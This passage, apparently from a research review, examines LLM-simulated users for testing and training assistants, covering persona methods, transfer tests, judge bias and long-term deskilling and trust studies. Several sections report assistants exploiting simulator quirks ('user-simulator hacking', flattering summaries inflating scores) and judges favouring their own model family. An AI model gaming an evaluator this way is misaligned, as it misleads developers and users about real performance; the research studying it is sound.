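3. One small model learns to turn the user's side of the conversation into 1,024 numbers, and another learns to turn the numbers back into instructions.
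4. The instructions go into the prompt of whichever model plays the user, along with eight examples from similar conversations.

Another model can generate new embeddings that resemble the learned ones, creating simulated users who are not copies of anyone in the data. The training data included about 170,000 English conversations from 26 public collections, many of them role-played customer service. The instructions include no details about specific products or orders, and training did not reward CUE for matching an assistant's success rate.

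Kantharuban and Mueller tested CUE on τ²-bench, using 483 of the conversations that people had held with GPT-5.2 for *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*. The table compares newly generated CUE users with no persona and with RealUserSim, which writes a persona from a real chatbot conversation. The first three columns of figures give the error in the assistant's overall success rate, in percentage points. The last three show how well the simulated users covered the range of real users' behaviour, where higher is better:

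| Model playing the user | Error, no persona | Error, RealUserSim | Error, CUE | Coverage, no persona | Coverage, RealUserSim | Coverage, CUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 35 | 32 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 | 5 | 10 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 31 | 12 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.83 |

CUE gave more varied behaviour with all three models. It made the success rate much more accurate with Gemini, but less accurate with Llama, and made no real difference with GPT-5.4 Mini. Llama had a smaller error without a persona than with either method, but its simulated users then showed almost none of the variety of real users.

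CUE can also imitate a particular person after reading that person's conversation. With Gemini, it was then somewhat better than a plain simulator at predicting which conversations would succeed, but it was about equal with GPT-5.4 Mini and slightly worse with Llama. The embeddings used for this imitation come from the same conversation that the simulator must re-enact, as do SimulatorArena's profiles, which also improved agreement with people. Kantharuban and Mueller trained CUE to ignore the task and its outcome, but they acknowledge that some of this information may get into the embeddings, a problem that the newly generated users avoid.

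CUE also carried over to other tasks without retraining. On SimulatorArena's writing tasks, with GPT-5.4 Mini as the user, CUE's document scores differed from those of the matching human conversations by 2.2 points out of 10, compared with 5.8 for RealUserSim. Scores for two people doing the same task differed by 0.9 to 1.5 points. On the original PRISM conversations, 81 per cent of CUE's conversations closely resembled some real person's style, more than with any other method. But CUE covered fewer of the real styles than two other trained simulators did. Only 69 per cent of the real conversations had a close match among CUE's, compared with 78 and 80 per cent for the other two.

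All of the τ²-bench results involve one assistant, so they do not show whether more varied users would rank several assistants as people do.

### Personas in a current benchmark

Other researchers already use invented personas to rank assistants. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested nine web-browsing AI agents on 74 tasks, such as finding a dinner within a store's special offers or hiring a freelancer. GPT-5.6 Terra played 44 personas from four groups: experts, older adults, young adults and practical people with a deadline. Each persona had 37 attributes. The persona put the task in its own words and answered the agent's questions. The agent never saw the persona's profile or the original instruction.

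On average, the agents met 68.9 per cent of a task's requirements when they received the original instruction and 44.1 per cent when a persona made the request. They met 50.4 per cent with expert personas and 40.2 per cent with older-adult personas. The agents' ranking also changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash came second on the original instructions but seventh with older-adult personas, while Grok 4.6 rose from sixth to first.

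The fall from 68.9 to 44.1 per cent overstates the effect of the personas. Any rewording can lose details, and Li and colleagues did not include a simulated user without a persona for comparison. In 11.2 per cent of the cases where a persona's request scored lower than the original, the main cause was the user asking the agent to stop for a review or a draft. The agent did as asked, but the automatic check marked this as a failure. Such stops were the main cause of 20 per cent of the experts' lower scores and under 4 per cent of the young adults'.

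The differences between the groups are better evidence that the person asking matters, because all four groups had the same tasks and simulator. But these differences do not show that real older adults would get the same results. A requirement that the user never mentioned caused 23 per cent of the older personas' lower scores, compared with 6 per cent for experts. Real older adults may leave out more than experts do, or GPT-5.6 Terra may be reproducing a stereotype. Li and colleagues did not compare the personas with real users, and they warn against applying the differences to real populations. The benchmark is useful for finding agents that cope badly when a request changes, but not for choosing an agent for older customers.

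### What data each kind of description needs

Researchers can write demographic personas with little or no new human data, since they can take the attributes from a census or invent them. This makes personas suitable for exploring which kinds of user might cause problems for an assistant. Researchers still need results from people in a real group to estimate how well an assistant serves that group, because a model may follow the demographic label and still misrepresent how people in the group behave.

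Descriptions of observed behaviour are more promising, but they require recorded conversations. A written profile in the style of SimulatorArena requires at least one conversation per simulated user, preferably from a different session than the one the simulator will re-enact. CUE requires a very large collection of conversations, but only once, and the trained system has been released. Its standard mix of users reflects the public datasets it was built from and may not resemble a particular firm's customers. CUE can also generate new users who resemble a chosen set of real ones, so a firm could start from its own customers' conversations, though Kantharuban and Mueller did not use this option in their main tests. Even then, customers who gave up on the assistant early, or never tried it, would leave little or no data for the simulator to learn from.

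## Do simulated users flatter systems that were tuned on them?

Simulated users can overrate systems that were tuned on them. In the clearest experiment, training an assistant against a role-playing language model raised its score with that model by 20 points out of 100, but people liked it no better than the version without this training. Training on simulated users can also produce assistants that people prefer. Whether it does seems to depend on how researchers build the simulator and what they reward.

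### Constant and selective bias

An assistant's simulated score has three parts:

S(a) = H(a) + b + f(a)

H(a) is the score that assistant a would get with people. The constant bias b is the same for every assistant, and the selective bias f(a) differs between them. When a developer compares assistants a and c, b cancels:

S(a) − S(c) = [H(a) − H(c)] + [f(a) − f(c)]

Suppose two assistants each succeed with 60 per cent of people and 75 per cent of simulated users. The developer of one then tunes it on the simulator and finds that the simulator accepts almost any reply that ends with a cheerful summary. That assistant's simulated score rises to 85 per cent, which puts it 10 points ahead of the other, but its success rate with people stays at 60 per cent.

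*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) recommends reporting which simulator a test used and keeping it the same across comparisons. This is good advice for removing the constant bias, but using the same simulator also gives developers a fixed target to tune on.

A simulator can have a large constant bias but a small selective one. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, GPT-6.1 Sol objected to the assistant about 16 percentage points more often than real users did, and GPT-6 Luna about 13 points more often. Real users objected more when the assistant challenged them. Sol's objections rose by an amount within 4 points of the real users' increase, while Luna's did not increase. Sol is therefore probably better for comparing a blunt assistant with a flattering one, even though its overall objection rate is further from that of real users.

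### The transfer test

A transfer test can reveal whether a simulator overstates the gains of assistants tuned on it. Researchers tune an assistant on simulator A, then measure its gain over the untuned version with A, with an unfamiliar simulator B, and with people. Similar gains in all three suggest the assistant learned something useful. A large gain with A that disappears with people suggests the assistant learned A's peculiarities. The test compares gains rather than raw scores because one simulator may be more demanding than the other.

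Joseph Suh and colleagues ran all three parts in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, using scores from two language-model judges as the reward. One copy was trained with a larger Qwen model instructed to play a user. Another was trained with the same larger model after it had been fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat. The unfamiliar simulator was trained on WildChat conversations from a different period, with different assistants.

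The researchers then recruited 283 people to write blog posts, stories or personal statements. Each participant worked with two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better reply at every turn.

| Assistant trained with | Gain with the role-playing simulator | Gain with the unfamiliar simulator | How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
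| Role-playing simulator | 20.0 points | 11.9 points | 50.6% |
| Simulator fine-tuned on real users | 20.2 points | 21.7 points | 58.1% |

The role-playing simulator gave the two trained assistants nearly equal scores, 88.5 and 88.7. People who compared the two directly preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator 57.3 per cent of the time. The role-playing simulator's bias towards the assistant trained with it was large enough to hide that difference from a developer who tested with that simulator alone.

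The unfamiliar simulator ranked the two assistants correctly, but it also showed a 12-point gain for an assistant that people did not prefer to the untrained one. The judges may be part of the reason, because the same two models scored the conversations during training and in this test, so the assistant could have adapted to them as well as to the simulator. A stricter transfer test would also use different judges.

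Suh and colleagues did use different judges on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. The assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator beat the untrained one 55.4 per cent of the time on this benchmark. Starting the training conversations with real users' opening messages raised this to 59.9 per cent, and adding random personas raised it to 61.3. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 68.4 per cent of the time. WildBench also comes from WildChat, so it may favour that assistant, but the human study did not use WildChat requests and still found an advantage.

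Using a stronger model to role-play users did not significantly improve the trained assistant, but using a larger fine-tuned simulator did, raising the assistant's win rate on WildBench to 75.0 per cent. The assistant was small, and the human test covered only writing. A more capable assistant might learn more from a weak simulator, or become better at exploiting it.

### Training that carried over to people

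Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, got better results from a role-playing simulator. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-4o mini as the user, to make it ask useful questions instead of answering vague requests straight away. For each possible reply, the simulator and assistant played out the next few turns. The reward for the reply was the average quality of these continuations:

R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + rating of the interaction

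The middle term penalises long conversations, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A language model gives the rating. Task success is measured against an outside standard, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem, working code, or similarity to a published article.

In simulated tests, the best version on mathematics solved 16.5 per cent of problems, compared with 12.5 per cent for the original model when prompted to ask questions. On documents, its interactivity rating rose from 62 to 92 out of 100. Then 201 people each wrote a document with one of the assistants. Training increased their satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time they spent by 10.4 per cent compared with the original model. The share who found the assistant highly engaging rose from 42.6 to 63.8 per cent.

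Wu and colleagues did not test the assistant with a second simulator, so it is unclear how much of the simulated gain was specific to GPT-4o mini. But the results with human participants show that a role-playing simulator can be useful for training an assistant. One participant complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given, which a patient simulated user might not complain about.

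Suh and colleagues modelled their human study on CollabLLM's but found no benefit from basic role-playing. They used a smaller assistant and rewarded it only with judges' scores. CollabLLM's reward included outside standards, which may have made it harder to earn by pleasing the simulator, though nobody has tested this.

### Cooks who practised with themselves

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that had most of the transfer test's parts but used a much simpler kind of AI. The experiment used a version of the video game Overcooked in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it on a plate. Both players receive the same points, so when one misjudges the other's next move, both score lower.

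Some AI cooks trained with copies of themselves or with a population of other AI cooks. Another trained with a model that imitated human players. The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They built the training partner from half of the recordings and a separate test partner from the other half.

The cooks that trained with AI partners scored very well with those partners and much worse with the test partner. For example, one cook learned to use only the top pot in a kitchen with two, so it waited for soup from that pot while its partner filled the other. The cook that trained with the human model used both pots.

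Sixty people then played with the AI cooks. The one trained with the human model did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people, unlike the simulated partner, were able to learn the other cooks' habits and work around them, for example by moving out of a cook's way.

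The test partner therefore inflated the advantage of training with a human model. It was built from the same kind of data and with the same imitation method as the training partner, so it was not a very independent simulator B. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) later found that such models do not cover the full range of human play, so they are not enough on their own for comparing training methods.

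Researchers have since tried more varied simulated partners, as in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), but they still test the resulting systems with people. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), 40 people each played six rounds with different AI cooks.

### More varied training partners

Language-model assistants can also learn the habits of one partner too well, which *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls "user-simulator hacking". The paper trained assistants with a simulated user and tested them with both that simulator and GPT-4.1. It also changed the simulator's temperature, which controls how much its replies vary. Training with a nearly deterministic user eventually made the assistant worse at its tasks, even as its training reward improved. An assistant trained with a more variable user held up better.

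Training with more realistic simulated users may also help. Phan and colleagues trained one assistant with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with MIMESIS-9B, their own simulator, which had learned 13 realistic habits such as changing requirements partway through. They tested both assistants in eight environments with nine other simulators. The assistant trained with MIMESIS-9B scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 points against 26.1 for the other assistant.

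Testing with nine unfamiliar simulators is stronger than testing with one, but no people took part. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, results from an unfamiliar simulator correctly showed which of two training methods was better, but they also showed a gain for the weaker method that people did not notice. The MIMESIS result therefore supports choosing MIMESIS-9B over GPT-5.5 as a training partner more strongly than it supports an estimate of how much real users would benefit.

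### Customers who never walk away

A simulator can react too favourably to particular behaviour even before anyone tunes a system on it. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, found this in sales, using data from 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Most of the customers were parents looking for a partner for an adult child. The customer paid in 793 cases.

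Chen took 374 of these conversations, about half of them with eventual buyers, and paused each at up to three points. At each pause, a language model wrote the customer's next message, using the real conversation so far and a profile of the customer. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). On average, simulated messages scored 0.40 higher than real ones for people who never bought and 0.09 higher for buyers. Among those who never bought, 25.1 per cent of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5 per cent of simulated ones. For example, when one real customer said "Busy", the simulated version asked how much the service cost.

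The size of the error depended on what the sales agent had just done:

| Sales agent's last message | Real customers considering a purchase | Simulated customers considering a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| Sales pitch | 45.3% | 75.2% |
| Push to close the sale | 41.4% | 52.1% |
| Answer to an objection | 26.6% | 43.6% |

A sales pitch looks 42 points better than a neutral question with real customers and about 70 points better with simulated ones. A developer who rewarded an agent for making simulated customers consider buying would probably end up with one that pitches too much. Chen did not train such an agent, so this is a prediction. The test also compares messages only at points where the real customer replied, so it leaves out customers who stopped writing.

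Chen also argues that better instructions cannot solve the problem, but the evidence for this is weaker. Telling the simulator that it could be impatient or uninterested reduced its average error from +0.24 to −0.04 stages. It still overstated the interest of people who never bought by 0.10 stages, and it now understated the interest of buyers by 0.19. Chen concludes that the instruction moved the error from one group to the other.

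But even a perfect simulator would show this pattern, because the conversation so far doesn't show who will buy later. Suppose that, after the same conversation, half of customers say they are busy and leave, while the other half ask the price and eventually buy. A perfect simulator gives each reply half the time. Its replies will seem too keen compared with those of customers who left, and too reluctant compared with those of customers who bought. The comparison of sales tactics does not have this problem, since it does not depend on who bought.

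### Models from the same family

An assistant and a simulator from the same company may share a writing style and assumptions that help them understand each other. The Overcooked agents that trained with copies of themselves are an extreme case. For language models, though, there is more evidence of favouritism when they act as judges than when they simulate users.

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, tested 25 configurations of models from six companies on τ²-bench. The correlation between an AI judge's ranking and the ranking from the benchmark's own check of task success was 0.94 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer and 0.93 when GPT-5.4 did. They conclude that the ranking does not depend on a shared model family. These correlations may not be enough to show that, because if the judge and the success check both used the same conversations, a customer that helped Claude assistants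 succeed would raise them in both rankings. A more direct test would be whether Claude assistants' lead in success rate shrinks when GPT-5.4 replaces Claude as the customer.

Other results also give little sign of favouritism by simulated users. In the coding benchmark SWE-INTERACT, the Claude and GPT simulators each ranked the other company's model first, although by small margins. Suh and colleagues used Qwen models for the assistants and for both kinds of training partner, yet only one kind produced an assistant that people preferred, so a shared model family cannot explain the difference.

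The effect of the judge was clearer. Bodhwani and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rate the same conversations on a seven-point scale, and compared the gap between their ratings for Claude assistants and for the others:

family effect = (Opus − GPT on Claude assistants) − (Opus − GPT on other assistants)

This was 0.75 points. Subtracting the second gap removes any difference in general strictness, so the remaining difference is specific to Claude assistants. Opus may rate them too high, GPT-5.5 may rate them too low, or both may be true.

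Such a bias matters most when assistants have similar success rates. The Opus judge preferred the less successful assistant in 31 per cent of pairs whose success rates differed by less than 10 points, and in under 1 per cent of pairs that were far apart. Other judges had similar trouble with close pairs, so a judge favouring its own model family is not the main cause. But a bias of 0.75 points could easily decide a close comparison between a Claude assistant and a rival.

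### A change of panel

Kang (2026), in *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking*, proves that replacing people with simulated personas can be equivalent to changing the panel of judges, like moving a test from New York to Jakarta. In Kang's terms, a method is a procedure for developing something, such as a way of tuning an assistant, and an artefact is what it submits for testing. In each round, the method submits an artefact w, a panel responds, and the benchmark combines the responses into one result o. The replacement is merely a change of panel if and only if two conditions hold:

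1. The method sees only the combined result, with no individual responses or identities.
2. The result depends only on the artefact, and not on who made it or what happened in earlier rounds.

The second condition says that there is a fixed distribution Q for which

P(o | w, method, history) = Q(o | w)

Kang concedes that the theorem looks "almost tautological", since its conditions closely match the definition of a change of panel. The theorem is useful for separating two ways a benchmark can go wrong.

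Kang gives an example of the first. Two voters assess each artefact, and the result is 1 if they disagree. In panel X, each voter has a 10 per cent chance of saying yes to artefact 0 and a 40 per cent chance of saying yes to artefact 1. In panel Y, the chances are 90 and 60 per cent. Both panels disagree 18 per cent of the time about artefact 0 and 48 per cent about artefact 1, so their combined results look identical. Suppose the method can also see individual votes. It submits artefact 0, then submits artefact 1 if the first voter said yes and artefact 0 again otherwise. Because the leaked vote determines the second submission, the chance of disagreement in the second round is 21 per cent with X and 45 per cent with Y.

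The theorem preserves the form of the benchmark but doesn't guarantee that the scores are correct, because people and personas can have completely different distributions Q. A panel of personas could meet both conditions and still rank every assistant in the opposite order to people, or flatter assistants tuned on it. It could flatter them without information about who did the tuning, because it responds to the behaviour that the tuning produced. Even a judge that prefers its own model family's writing style can meet the second condition, as long as it reacts to the text and not to a label.

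Kang also calculates how many persona evaluations a comparison needs. If individual results vary with standard deviation σ and two assistants' true persona averages differ by Δ, the chance of ranking them wrongly is at most δ when each has

L ≥ (4σ² / Δ²) × ln(1/δ)

evaluations. With σ = 1, Δ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, that is about 300 per assistant. Kang describes making a persona benchmark as useful for decisions as a field experiment as a question of sample size. That is true only if personas and people prefer the same assistants. Extra personas give a more precise estimate of what personas prefer, however far that is from what people prefer.

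In principle, a team test with several turns can meet the conditions. Kang allows the artefact to be a whole way of interacting, so a developer could submit a finished assistant. The assistant would see the user's messages during each conversation, but the developer would receive only the final average. In practice, developers read transcripts to find out what went wrong, and the centaur evaluation lets them request these. Training on a simulator reveals even more, since the training program receives a reward for each conversation. Phan and colleagues also had a coaching model read the simulated user's private reasoning and turn it into advice for training the assistant. This raised the average score with the nine other simulators from 29.5 to 31.1, but it breaks the first condition.

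The second condition is easier to meet with simulated users, who can start every conversation with no memory of the last. A person who tries several assistants may judge the third by what the first two did, and may react to a brand name. Hiding the names and giving each person only one assistant would reduce both effects.

Withholding transcripts would satisfy the first condition, but developers would lose much of what they could learn from a team test. It is more practical to let them study transcripts from one simulator while they tune, and to reserve a different simulator, different judges and a group of real users for the final comparison.

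## Can a simulator show learning, trust and loss of skill over many sessions?

A simulated user that keeps no memory between conversations makes it easier to compare assistants fairly, but it can't show how people change as they keep using an assistant. Some newer simulators keep a memory of earlier sessions, but nobody seems to have checked whether the simulated users' trust and skills change over weeks or months as those of real people do.

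A single session can show how far someone relies on an assistant that day. With repeated use, people also learn what the tool is good at, adjust their trust after its mistakes, and get better or worse at the work themselves. Giving a simulator the transcripts of earlier sessions only partly reproduces these changes, because reading a transcript does not change what the model can do. For example, a person may be worse at fractions after ten sessions in which an assistant did them all. A language model that reads the ten transcripts can still add fractions as well as before, so it would have to imitate the person's loss of skill.

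### An invented example with ten sessions

Suppose a person's unaided score changes in each session by

2(1 − d) − 3d points

where d is the share of the work the person delegates to the assistant. Doing all the work adds 2 points per session and delegating all of it takes away 3. Suppose also that the person starts with an unaided score of 60, that the assistant gets 90 per cent of the delegated work right, and that the person does the rest at their current unaided level. All of these numbers are made up for illustration.

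| | Delegates 90% (d = 0.9) | Delegates 30% (d = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in unaided score per session | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| Unaided score, start → after ten sessions | 60 → 35 | 60 → 65 |
| Team score, start → after ten sessions | 87 → 84.5 | 69 → 72.5 |
| Uplift, start → after ten sessions | 27 → 49.5 | 9 → 7.5 |
| Team score with a memoryless simulator | 87 every time | 69 every time |

The heavy delegator loses 25 points of skill and the light one gains 5, while the memoryless simulator's scores stay the same throughout. A test with real people could also miss the loss if it measured only the team's score, which falls by just 2.5 points. Uplift is an even worse measure, because it nearly doubles as the heavy delegator's own ability declines.

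A person who never used the assistant would gain 2 points per session and reach 80, so the light delegator has missed 15 points of learning despite improving. An evaluation over many sessions therefore needs unaided tests and a comparison group that works without the assistant.

### What happens to people's unaided work

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments, with 1,222 participants in total, in which they took an assistant away from people and tested them without it. In the second experiment, people solved three easy fraction problems alone and then practised on 11 more. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, with the solutions already in its instructions. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three final problems.

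In the first experiment, people who had practised with GPT-5 solved 57 per cent of the final problems, compared with 74 per cent for those who had practised alone. This gap was probably exaggerated, because the experiment excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak participants could pass that check with GPT-5's help. The second experiment used the unaided problems at the start for the check instead, and the gap was smaller, at 71 against 77 per cent.

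The results also differed by how people said they had used the assistant:

| Use of GPT-5 in the second experiment | Solved afterwards | Skipped afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers (61% of the AI group) | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification (27%) | 76% | 5% |
| Not used (12%) | 89% | 7% |
| Control group without GPT-5 | 77% | 7% |

These groups had similar scores at the start, but people chose how to use GPT-5, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. The whole session also lasted only about 15 minutes. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a longer trial by Bastani and colleagues, in which some of roughly 1,000 high-school students had unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. These students scored 48 per cent higher than the control group during practice, but 17 per cent lower in a later exam without AI.

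Professionals can learn less with AI too. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a programming library new to all of them. Half had help from GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent. The paper reports a smaller gap of 4.15 marks out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

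Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| Pattern | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then delegated everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
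| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups are very small, and more curious programmers may have asked better questions. Still, programmers in the first and last patterns both let the AI write the code, and their quiz scores are far apart. The share of work someone delegates, which is the only input in the invented example, may therefore be a poor guide to how much they learn. A simulator would also have to reproduce what people do with the AI's answers.

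The effect may also depend on the person. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked more like AI-assisted work improved more slowly, except those who had qualified for major contests that ban AI. The data are observational, so slower learners may have turned to AI more often.

### Does skill come back?

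Unlike the programmers, who were learning something new, doctors who perform colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) already have a skill they could lose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced a system to mark possible growths on the screen. In the three months before the system was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they performed without the system. The study covered 1,443 procedures but was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

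A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had a similar system, while they used it, and after its removal. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
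|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in some procedures when their work without it was measured, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary.

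That explanation fits both studies, but the Norwegian trial can't rule out a lasting loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends down to an odds ratio of 0.76, which would mean a fall from about 28 to 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The less experienced doctors had on average spent 17 more months in the study by the last phase than in the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

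A month-long study of fake news also suggests that the timing of the unaided test matters. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged whether news pictures and their headlines were real, in sessions at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks. In each session, they judged some items alone, discussed them with a GPT-4o chatbot, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised accuracy on the discussed items by about 21 percentage points.

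Participants' accuracy on the new items at the end of the session was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. Their accuracy at the start of the session, before they used the chatbot, was only 6.8 points lower, which could be due to chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness caused some of the decline, and that participants partly recovered between sessions. There was no control group, so we can't tell whether accuracy would have fallen without the chatbot.

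A realistic simulator would therefore need to model at least a short slump after using AI and a slower gain or loss that lasts between sessions. Researchers do not yet know how large either effect is in most kinds of work.

### How trust changes after mistakes

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how people adjust to an assistant's track record. Participants answered 30 questions on topics such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first experiment, 123 participants talked with GPT-4.5 and learned the correct answer after each conversation. The researchers told the model to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations.

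Their trust changed quickly. When the always-right assistant disagreed with a participant, it won them over 80 per cent of the time in the first conversation and 95 per cent in the fourth. For the always-wrong assistant, the rate fell from 56 to 35 per cent. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that this adjustment depended on feedback:

| | Assistant with a good record | Assistant with a bad record |
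|---|---|---|
| Participants learn the correct answers | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| Participants do not learn them | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

People who received no feedback did not become more sceptical of an AI that constantly made errors. A simulated user might well become sceptical, because a capable model can often recognise a wrong answer without feedback. It would then seem to learn from experience where people don't. Nobody has published this comparison, but researchers could run it by giving simulated users the same five conversations with and without feedback.

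All five conversations took place in one sitting, so they show how trust adjusts to a short record but not how it develops at work. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (Kahr et al., 2025) interviewed logistics experts about their long-term work with an AI planning system. According to the summary in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), the experts came to trust the system even though they knew it was imperfect. Their trust also depended on whether the system was transparent and consistent.

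*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI in three waves. It concludes that their trust in AI for complex technical tasks may have grown beyond their ability to check its work. The waves had only 21, 36 and 23 participants, so some of the change could come from differences in who answered. Neither study provides a curve of trust over time that a simulator could be tested against.

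*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* also notes that long-term studies usually track whether people rely on AI appropriately, not whether they can still reason without it. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), records of AI use have the same gap because they reveal the use of skills far more readily than their acquisition. This is a problem for fine-tuned user models, which learn from such records, because even a million chatbot conversations contain very little about what the users could do after closing the chat.

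### Models that learn too well

Language models can adapt to feedback within a conversation, but they do it differently from people. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave three psychological tests to 360 people and five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

In one test, the player repeatedly draws from four decks of cards. Two decks pay more at first but lose money in the long run. All five models scored higher than people, and four came close to the best known strategies. The models relied more on accumulated past results than people did, and more consistently chose the option that looked best.

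In another test, players bet on which colour of box hid a coin. People bet cautiously when the odds were nearly even and raised their bets as the odds improved, while the models' bets changed much less. One model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored lower than people on this test.

Li and colleagues gave the models the same instructions as the participants and did not ask them to imitate people. The results therefore show how these models learn by default, and a good persona might make them behave more like people. Without one, a simulated user could work out an assistant's strengths much faster than a real user would.

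Training on human choices does not necessarily solve this. Binz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on data from 160 psychology experiments and called the result Centaur. (The name is unrelated to centaur evaluations.) In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur in two ways. They first gave it a participant's real choices so far and measured how well it predicted the next one. Then they let it make all the choices itself, as a simulated user must.

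An example shows why the two tests can give different results. Suppose someone chooses option A 50 times, notices that it has stopped giving rewards, and then chooses option B 50 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice gets 98 of the 99 later choices right. But if the model starts with A and then repeats its own choices, it never switches to B.

Centaur had a milder version of this problem. In one task, the first option paid out 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, until the odds swapped after 50 rounds. The choices to be predicted came from a standard mathematical model of learning, not from real participants. Centaur predicted them better than the ordinary Llama model of the same size, but when it played by itself it adapted less to the swap, and in some runs it never switched.

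The other two tasks did use human data. In one, people explore more when they have more rounds left to benefit from what they find. Centaur predicted their choices well but did not show this pattern when it played by itself. In the other, which was not in Centaur's training data, players sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. Centaur stuck to the old rule far more often than people did.

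Off-the-shelf models can thus adapt faster than people, so a simulated user built on one might abandon a failing assistant too soon. A model trained on human choices can adapt more slowly than people and might never abandon the assistant. The distinction between predicting and acting also applies to simulators trained to write a user's next message. They may predict messages in real conversations well but fail to lose trust at the right time when they run the whole conversation.

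### Ten summaries, with and without fatigue

Gröner and Chiou compared real and simulated users over repeated interactions in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*. An assistant summarised Wikipedia articles, and the user edited each summary to suit an audience, such as young children or busy managers. One version of the assistant learned from up to five earlier pairs of original and edited summaries, another kept a list of the user's preferences, and a third learned nothing. They measured success by how little the user changed the summary.

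GPT-4o played the simulated users, who each edited 20 summaries. Both learning assistants did better than the third assistant after a single example, then stopped improving. Gröner and Chiou think GPT-4o's edits were so consistent and exaggerated that one example was enough to learn from.

The 30 people in the human experiment edited ten summaries each. The assistant that learned from examples did not improve significantly. The assistant that kept a list did, but the eight people who used it seemed tired and mostly cut sentences. Tired users make fewer changes, and a summary with fewer changes is scored as better. Gröner and Chiou therefore concluded that neither way of learning was worthwhile, the opposite of what the simulation suggested.

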